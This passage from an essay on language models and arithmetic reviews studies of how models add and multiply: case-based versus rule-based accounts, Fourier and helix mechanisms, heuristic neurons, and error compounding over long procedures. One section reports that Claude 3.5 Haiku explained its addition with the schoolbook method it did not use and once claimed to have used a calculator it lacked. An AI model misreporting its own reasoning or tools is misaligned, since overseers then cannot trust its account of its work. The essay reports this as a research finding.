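When a model fails on longer numbers, the cause could be their length. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by testing models on sums no longer than those in their training data. They took all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, about 10,000, and removed the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. They trained GPT-2 on the rest and tested it on the removed sums.

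When they instead removed 30 per cent of the sums at random, GPT-2 got all the missing ones right. With the square removed, it had more training data but failed on sums in the middle of the square and succeeded near the edges. A rule for addition would work equally well in both places. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model relied on similar sums it had seen, which they call case-based reasoning. When they reduced the side of the square from 20 to 10, the failures disappeared, presumably because every missing sum then had close neighbours in the training data. The failures persisted when they moved the square, extended the numbers to 500 or evened out how often each number appeared.

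They then trained GPT-2 to write out the column addition before answering. The failures now formed triangles. The model could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which needs the tens step 4 + 4 + 1, a step that appeared in no training sum. Hu and colleagues treat this as more evidence against rule-following, but it can also support the opposite reading. A learner that followed the procedure perfectly, but had memorised its 200 possible steps one by one and missed a few, would fail in the same way. Hu and colleagues' own definition allows rule-based reasoning to rest on a finite set of memorised steps, as long as a reasonable training set can cover them.

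The result for direct answers is harder to explain away. The gap removed every sum in which both tens digits were 4 or 5, so a column adder with separate steps for the tens would also be missing some of those steps. But such an adder should fail almost up to the edge of the gap, and GPT-2 didn't.

Larger models did better. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and is probably rare in ordinary text. It got 97.5 per cent of the sums right in a much larger gap, compared with almost 100 per cent when they removed sums at random. Llama 2 7B, trained on base 9 after its ordinary pretraining, showed no clear hole, but one appeared when the researchers replaced the nine digits with the letters A to I. Hu and colleagues infer that pretraining had given the model patterns suited to familiar digits rather than a general ability to learn rules from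 examples. Even so, GPT-3.5's score in the gap makes the claim that transformers in general reason from cases too strong.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small model on binary addition and multiplication and reached a different conclusion. In binary, a small change to the input can change many digits of the output, so inferring answers from similar-looking examples works badly. Their model still handled new cases, and they concluded that it converted the tokens into internal values and calculated with those. How a network represents numbers, and how much of the range its examples cover, may therefore matter as much as its architecture.

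### New symbols and swapped numbers

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested models without retraining them, using addition problems with numbers of up to 20 digits. They reasoned that someone who understands addition should be able to add in any notation and get the same answer for A + B and B + A.

For the notation test, they replaced the ten digits with ten letters, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae". The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained column addition and gave two worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

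| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
| GPT-4o | 93.39 | 9.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.16 | 55.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.34 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.23 | 10.97 |

The paper's abstract gives accuracy with letters as 7.5 per cent or less, but its tables give higher figures for several models. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

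One objection is that the letters test an extra skill. To add "dcce" and "dae" by this method, a model has to look up each pair in an unfamiliar table, look up a second pair whenever there is a carry, and keep its place throughout. A person who adds well would also be slow at this and make mistakes, though Yan and colleagues did not give people the same task. The scores partly support the objection. The last model in the table, a Llama trained further on long written reasoning, did far better with letters than the ordinary Llama. Gemini, which also reasons at length before answering, got more than half right, so working carefully through the steps evidently makes up for part of the loss.

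Still, the results with letters show that skill with ordinary digits does not carry over. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on ordinary sums, its accuracy on them rose from 83 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy with letters fell from 0.58 per cent to zero. Training on letters raised accuracy with letters to 31 per cent, but the model then got no ordinary sums right. If the model had used one procedure for addition in both tasks, training on one should have improved the other, or at least harmed it less.

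For the order test, Yan and colleagues counted the pairs for which a model got A + B right but B + A wrong. With the software set to choose the most probable token, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 13,324 of 50,000 pairs, Llama 3 8B on 11,918 and Qwen2.5-7B on 7,442. The average is about 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent given in the paper.

Most of these violations seem to follow from how often the models get sums wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 43 per cent of sums right. If its errors on the two orders were unrelated, it would get A + B right and B + A wrong on 0.43 × 0.57, or about 25 per cent, of pairs, and the observed figure is 27 per cent. The same calculation gives 14 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, against an observed 15. The comparison is rough, because Yan and colleagues measured overall accuracy with random sampling.

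Violations that recur every time a problem is sampled are more informative, because chance errors would very rarely do so. Yan and colleagues also drew ten random samples for each problem and counted the pairs that showed the violation in all ten. They found only 6 such pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 151 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 1,771 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, or about 3.5 per cent. For those pairs, the order of the numbers consistently affected what the model computed.

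Yan and colleagues also argue that accuracy falls for numbers of four to six digits and then recovers for eight to ten, a pattern that neither a calculator nor a tired person would produce. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't show this clearly. The model's accuracy falls from 99 per cent at one digit to 79 per cent at nine, stays level until thirteen and then falls to 58 per cent at twenty.

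### Competence and performance

People make mistakes in long sums too, and we don't conclude that they can't add. The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, drawn in the 1960s, explains why. Competence is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with that knowledge when tired, distracted or short of memory. In arithmetic, competence is having the procedure for adding, and performance is how well a person carries it out on a given day. Hu and colleagues found that models trained to quote and follow a written rule still sometimes dropped a digit, and they compare this to people miscopying digits or forgetting a carry.

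Someone could use this distinction to excuse any error. Kripke's objection to dispositions applies here, because calling an answer a slip assumes that we know which rule the system has. We could mistake a network that computed quus perfectly for an adder that always slips when either number is 57 or more. We therefore need evidence from the pattern of errors to claim competence.

Slips should be about equally likely in every column of a sum. If a model gets each column right with probability p, it gets a sum with n columns right with probability pⁿ, which falls smoothly as n grows. Barman and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1B got 94 per cent of sums right on numbers of up to 15 digits. If those sums typically had eight columns, the model made an error in about 0.7 per cent of columns, and at that rate it would get about 89 per cent of 17-digit sums right. It got 0.1 per cent right on numbers of 16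 and 17 digits, so a steady rate of slips can't explain the sudden drop.

Slips should also vary from one attempt to the next, and they shouldn't depend on whether similar sums appeared in training. Errors caused by a gap in competence recur on the same inputs, and someone who understands the gap can predict them. For example, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models that write a sum from left to right seem to guess each carry from the next column alone. This fails when the digits in that column add up to 9, because the carry then depends on columns further to the right. In 149 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on the units. A model that uses this method will go wrong on such sums far more often than on others of the same length. However, an error can be explainable and still be a slip, as when a person forgets a carry. So although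 *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that most errors by leading models on long sums can be explained, those errors may not come from gaps in competence.

A sudden drop in accuracy isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule, either. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display fails on every sum that needs nine digits, although its circuit embodies the rule. A longer display and more copies of the same circuit solve the problem without a new rule, which shows that the display was at fault. The equivalent test for a language model is to remove a suspected obstacle without supplying any part of the procedure. Barman and colleagues' column labels come close to this, and the rise from 0 to 34 per cent suggests that the model had learned more about addition than we would infer from its score of zero. The remaining failures could come from another obstacle or from a missing rule.

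Teachers check whether a child is following a rule by asking to see the working, and they forgive a wrong digit if the method is right. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* casts doubt on this test for language models, because their written steps are just more output. The alternative is to trace the calculation inside the network.

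## How trained networks add

Several research groups have traced how networks compute a sum in a single forward pass. The clearest result comes from a small network that does only one kind of addition. Large pretrained models add ordinary numbers in a related way, but the evidence about them is less complete, and researchers disagree about whether their method is an algorithm.

### Addition modulo 113

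Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 36 + 59 is still 95, but 78 + 60 is 138 − 113 = 25. Each number from 0 to 112 has its own token, so the task involves no digits or carrying.

The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

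The trained network treats the numbers like positions on a clock face with 113 hours. Adding b to a turns the hand further round, and passing the top of the clock takes care of the remainder. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 work on the philosophy of these systems, describes the method as composing rotations. In symbols, choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The vectors for the two input tokens supply the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

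cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last matrix then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, so this step is a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

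One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong one 0.998. The network solves this problem by adding up the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A smaller case shows why this helps. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and use the frequencies 1 and 2:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
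| Score for k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score for k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answer. With both frequencies, the gap grows to 1.60, because wrong answers that score high on one frequency score low on the other.

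Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that cosines at the five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. The MLP layer's activity represents the result in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they removed those directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

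They also tracked the mechanism during training and found that it formed gradually, well before accuracy on the unseen pairs improved. Accuracy then rose suddenly as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Without this penalty or some similar measure, the network never generalised. In Farné and colleagues' model, the penalty had a similar effect, favouring the rule over memorised exceptions.

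This is a real algorithm for the task. The identities hold for every a and b, so the network doesn't need a separate entry for each pair, and it succeeds on the 70 per cent of pairs that were left out of its training data. The network does well on the four criteria for explicit representation, because it uses the same ten directions for all pairs and removing them destroys its ability to add. Like a calculator, however, it implements the rule without containing a description it could consult.

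However, the algorithm works only on a fixed set of numbers. Training had to set the angle for each of the 113 tokens individually, so a new token would have no angle without further training. Adding modulo 127 would also require different frequencies. Column addition doesn't have to be relearned for new numbers or a different modulus.

Other networks learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism, and in which networks without attention used far more frequencies than one-layer transformers. So even in this simple task, we cannot tell which algorithm a network uses from the fact that it generalises.

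### Waves in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found clocks in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, even though ordinary sums don't wrap around. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.7 per cent of new questions right. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers.

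Some layers favoured all the numbers near 108, the right answer. Others favoured every even number, or every number ending in 8. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a wave with a period of 10, and a pattern that covers one broad region is a wave with a very long period. The long waves estimate the size of the answer, and the short ones pick out the exact number near that estimate.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out the long or the short waves and measuring the percentage of correct answers that remained:

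| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (approximate size) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The model's errors also fit the explanation. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

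The short waves come from ordinary pretraining. In GPT-2 XL, the learned vectors for number tokens already contain strong patterns with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from scratch, these patterns did not appear, and the network reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy, often missing by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54 per cent, but 100 per cent when the researchers gave it pretrained number vectors and kept them fixed during training.

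They found similar waves in two models that had no extra training on sums. They couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all of those models' errors on these sums were multiples of ten, as we would expect if a model got the last digit right but misjudged the size of the total. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that added column by column and made a mistake in the tens column would also be off by a multiple of ten.

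### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed an exact formula for how models represent numbers. They studied three models without further training (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

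where C is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. The list in brackets has nine entries, one that grows steadily with a and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. With a single period, the formula would trace a helix, like a spiral staircase on which height shows the size of the number and direction shows its remainder. On the circle with period 10, 36 lies at the same point as 46 and 96. The period of 100 was partly the researchers' choice, because it suits a base-10 number system.

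To test the formula, they gave GPT-J a sum whose first number was not a, and replaced that number's vector with helix(a). At the layer where this had the most effect, it raised the score of a + b by 7.21 on average. Inserting the model's own vector for a raised the score by 8.34, so helix(a), which uses only nine numbers, had about 86 per cent of the effect of the full vector of 4,096. A polynomial with nine terms raised the score by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

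Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the answer. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b there, and later MLP layers turn it into scores. GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of the sums when only 1 per cent of its MLP neurons (the entries of the intermediate vector inside each MLP layer) were active as usual and the others were held at their average values.

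The addition itself is the least certain step. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that MLP layers multiply cosines and sines as in the identities above, but they could not isolate this calculation, and they report that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. Their detailed account describes GPT-J, which got only 80.5 per cent of the sums right, and they intervened only on sums that it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98 per cent right, the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer.

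GPT-J also represents numbers in ways other than the helix. For multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix preserved less of the relevant information than a general statistical summary of the same size.

### Circuits for separate digits

A circle with period 10 gives only the last digit of a three-digit answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of MLP neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds separately. ("Modular" here means made of separable parts, not involving remainders.) They gave models three-digit sums without carries and identified the neurons whose activity best distinguished the digit pairs in each column.

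They then copied the activity of one group of neurons from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units neurons control only the units digit, copying their activity from the second sum into the first should produce 573. The table shows the percentage of cases in which copying changed the model's answer to exactly the intended number, using the best setting for each group.

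| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

All but one of these rates exceed the 10 to 15 per cent that Levy and Geva achieved by changing a digit of the input. The exception is the tens digit in Llama 3 70B, at 15 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the columns are partly separate. Transplanting the units neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of an answer with a changed tens digit by 11. The groups are also large, since an average of 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them.

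The results in the table come only from the main experiments, which left out carries, so a model could solve each sum as three separate one-digit problems. Baeumel and colleagues conclude from a supplementary experiment that Llama 3 8B uses the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but reached a different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many simple rules that each cover part of the inputs, rather than following a robust algorithm or memorising sums.

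The paper's running example is 226 − 68, which equals 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns in a single input, such as whether the first number is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. Each neuron has only a small effect, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest.

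The researchers found the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for arithmetic. When everything else was held at its average activity, these parts preserved 96 per cent of the score that Llama 3 8B gives to the correct answer, relative to its highest score. This shows that they had found the right parts of the model, but not that heuristics explain 96 per cent of its arithmetic. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a heuristic, based on sufficient overlap between the inputs that activated the neuron and those the heuristic should cover.

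Two experiments tested whether the heuristics produce the answers. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. In the second experiment, they worked out which heuristics apply to each problem and disabled neurons from those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons from other heuristics. The result is strong evidence that the heuristics produce the answers, because the researchers used only the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons its answer would depend on.

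On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Some neurons also fail to respond to inputs that fit their pattern. For instance, a neuron that usually responds when the first number is even might miss 226. The heuristics appeared early in Pythia-6.9B's training and developed gradually, and the researchers found no sign that a different method had come first.

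### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination of size and last digit when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". One path combines rough values of the two numbers into an estimate near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and the model combines the two results to get 95.

This works because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate places the answer between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. The method needs no separate step for the carry, because 85, the result of forgetting to carry, falls outside that range. Lindsey and colleagues also found the last-digit path's component for 6 and 9 active in other contexts that require the same addition, such as citations where a journal's year follows from its volume number.

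When asked how it got 95, however, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its training text contains many explanations of that method. Learning to predict those explanations is a separate task from learning to predict sums, and nothing in the training makes the model's explanation match the way it adds.

The model's accounts of its own arithmetic are sometimes right. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal calculation, which used the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace suggested that it was guessing. A correct description of column addition is therefore poor evidence that a model adds in columns.

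### Algorithm or collection of shortcuts

Kantamneni and Tegmark say that GPT-J uses an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues say that it uses heuristics. Part of this dispute is about the level of description. A neuron that activates when a sum ends in 5 implements a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account, and reads a position on the period-10 circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism.

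Partial rules can also combine into a complete method. An exact last digit and an estimate within 4 of the answer always determine the right sum, so if both were reliable, it would be misleading to call the combination a shortcut. In GPT-J, the helix for a + b suggests that the partial results are combined in one shared structure, as they would be in an algorithm. But some neurons fail to respond to some inputs they should respond to, which is evidence against an algorithm, because a step in an algorithm applies whenever its condition holds.

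Even a perfect version of this method would be hard to extend to longer numbers. For sums up to 198, the estimate has to be accurate to about 2 per cent. For two ten-digit numbers, it would have to be accurate to a few units in twenty billion, unless the model had further circles for the digits in between. Column addition avoids this problem by repeating one small step for each digit. We would therefore expect a model that relies on size and last digit to do well on short sums and worse on long ones, because long sums require a much more precise estimate.

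Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for shortcuts in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. They argue that a model learns to predict each digit of an answer from as few input digits as possible. In 27 × 38, for instance, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on products of numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95 per cent for the first and last digits but fell to about 10 per cent in the middle. This pattern matched their measure of how well a few input digits predict each digit of the answer.

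The match supports Deng and colleagues' claim about which digits models learn first. But it does not show that the models have no algorithm, because they compare only the models' answers with the inputs. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the inputs, so a model that had partly learned the full procedure would also get that digit right first. Their argument is also based mainly on multiplication, where each middle digit depends on many more input digits than in addition.

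A mechanism can also look disorganised because researchers analyse it with the wrong mathematics. Small networks that learned multiplication modulo a prime seemed to need almost every frequency, so researchers concluded that the networks' method was less orderly than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the apparent disorder came from analysing the networks with waves suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which leaves 6. When analysed with waves suited to multiplication, the same networks used only a few frequencies, as in addition.

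The same could be true of the bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories themselves and that the model may divide up the problem differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula they had chosen in advance, so they run the opposite risk of reading too much order into the model.

Large models meet the criteria for explicit representation much less well than the network that adds modulo 113. Researchers can locate the parts involved, and changing those parts often changes the answer as predicted, though in Llama 3 70B a transplanted digit had the exact intended effect in only 15 to 33.5 per cent of cases. Many different sums use the same neurons, but subtraction depends on mostly different ones. Among the 100 most important neurons for each digit in a layer, Baeumel and colleagues found an overlap of 9 to 20 per cent between the two operations.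 The evidence on variables is weakest, because these experiments used numbers short enough to fit in one token in most of the models, and GPT-J appears to represent numbers from 100 up differently from smaller ones. None of the studies found a stored description of addition that the model uses.

All the large models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and *The Discrete-Log Clock*, the most recent study, uses small networks again. Newer models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of other sizes could learn other algorithms, and that a model with a separate token for each digit, such as Gemma 2 9B, must also have a way to combine the digits.

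## How reliably models carry out a procedure

The mechanisms traced in the last section give the right answer to most short sums. Long procedures are harder because one wrong step usually makes the result wrong. A model's reliability on a procedure is the chance that it gets every step of a run right.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability p, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. As with the columns of a long sum, the chances of getting each step right multiply, so a run of n steps succeeds with probability

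P(no errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model gets one step in a hundred wrong (p = 0.01), a run of 15 steps succeeds 86 per cent of the time, but a run of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent. With p = 0.001, half of all runs contain a mistake by about 693 steps. For any p, that length is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.5, which is n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 0.69/p.

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent extends the procedure it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, though the same rise looks minor on a test of short questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

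Real errors are seldom fully independent. The formula can overestimate how often long runs succeed if an early mistake makes later ones more likely, and it underestimates this if the model corrects some of its mistakes. Errors can also cluster in particular problems. A model might get every step wrong on 1 per cent of problems, perhaps because it misreads their format, and every step right on the rest. Its average error rate would be 0.01, as before, but 99 per cent of its 100-step runs would succeed. So we can't work out how often long runs succeed from the average error rate alone.

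### Sums of up to 100 digits

For *AI-rithmetic*, Alex Bie and colleagues at Google tested leading models on addition. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They ignored commas and accepted a reply with several numbers if any of them was exactly right. Every model that worked without code became significantly less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Rewording the question did not help much.

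Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456, or 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. A random answer would do so about 0.002 per cent of the time.

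The other kind is a close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, the model might begin its answer to 10 + 19 with a 3. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors, not of all its answers, that fit one of the two descriptions.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4 |
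| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6 |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which could be thousands of digits long.

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects how it misaligns them. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so a 30-digit number fills ten tokens exactly, but a 31-digit number ends with a single-digit token. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places, which is one whole token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one digit per token, typically shifted it by one place. These models misaligned numbers more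 often than the models with three-digit tokens.

Bie and colleagues also tested whether close carry errors are independent. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and chose a value of p for each model that matched its error rate on these sums. They counted how many close carries each model got right before its first error. The counts were close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

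The misalignments look more like a gap in competence than slips, at least in GPT-5, because we can predict which lengths will cause them. With close carries, we can predict which columns are at risk, but failures on particular columns look random. This suggests a noisy method of computing carries more than a missing rule.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes an explanation of this noise that Wen and colleagues proposed for ten-digit addition. They suggest that the model estimates a carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 149 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 15, so the carry into the hundreds is 9/10 + 15/100 = 1.05, rounded down to 1. If noise pushes the estimate just below 1, the model drops the carry and answers 305 instead of 405. Wen and colleagues found that errors did cluster where this quantity was close to a whole number.

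Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. It still made errors when it did not use the program or miscopied the result.

A model told to write just the answer may still reason in writing first. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures what models can do without a chain of thought, reports that some models are very hard to stop from reasoning at length. The scores in *AI-rithmetic* therefore can't be assumed to measure a single forward pass.

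### Multiplication in newer models

The models in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do much better on short problems. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 98.5 per cent of four-digit multiplications right even without writing out any steps. If its errors were independent, though, a calculation that needed 46 such products would go wrong about half the time.

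Small models are still far from this level. Bolton and colleagues gave five of them 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four digits, and left room for little more than the answer. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8 per cent right. The larger Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 per cent right, but its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. We would expect this from a model that estimates the size of an answer separately from its exact digits.

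When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7 per cent of the time. Chance would give about 44 per cent, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity. The model seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models, at just under 70 per cent, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

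Bolton and colleagues also found that Wen and colleagues' account of carries fitted these products worse than a flat line. They point out that a model reads the digits it has already written before writing the next one, so errors in different digits of an answer are not strictly independent.

### Procedures with many written steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan anything or recall any facts, so any failure must be in carrying out the procedure.

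Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy then fell quickly. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn.

The error rate also rose during a run, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a controlled mixture of right and wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. But the models, including the largest, did worse as the history contained more wrong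 answers. This is probably because training rewards plausible continuations of a text, and another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a text full of wrong totals.

Models trained to reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when all their earlier answers were wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

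Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the largest number they could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Answering directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With written reasoning, the results were very different:

| Model | Steps at 80 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
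| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. However, the steps are simple, and the task does not require 2,176 of them in sequence, because a sum can be split into parts and added in any order.

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures that are harder to rearrange. Each prompt gives two numbers and a list of instructions such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂", each of which applies one arithmetic operation to earlier results. They tested 15 models with openly available weights, most of them trained to reason in writing, with output limits of at least 32,000 tokens. On average, the models got 63 per cent of five-step procedures right and 20 per cent of 95-step procedures. When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, not just the most recent ones, average accuracy fell by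 24 percentage points.

These averages can't come from one constant error rate. A model that got 63 per cent of five-step procedures right would make an error on about 9 per cent of steps, and would almost never complete 95 steps. The averages mix strong models with weak ones, and two of the models did badly at every length. But some of the largest models also declined steeply. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, lost more than 55 points between the shortest procedures and the longest.

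Panda and colleagues found that many of the failures were replies that stopped before the last step, gave an answer too early or contained no answer, rather than wrong calculations. Models also hardly ever replaced a wrong first answer with a right one.

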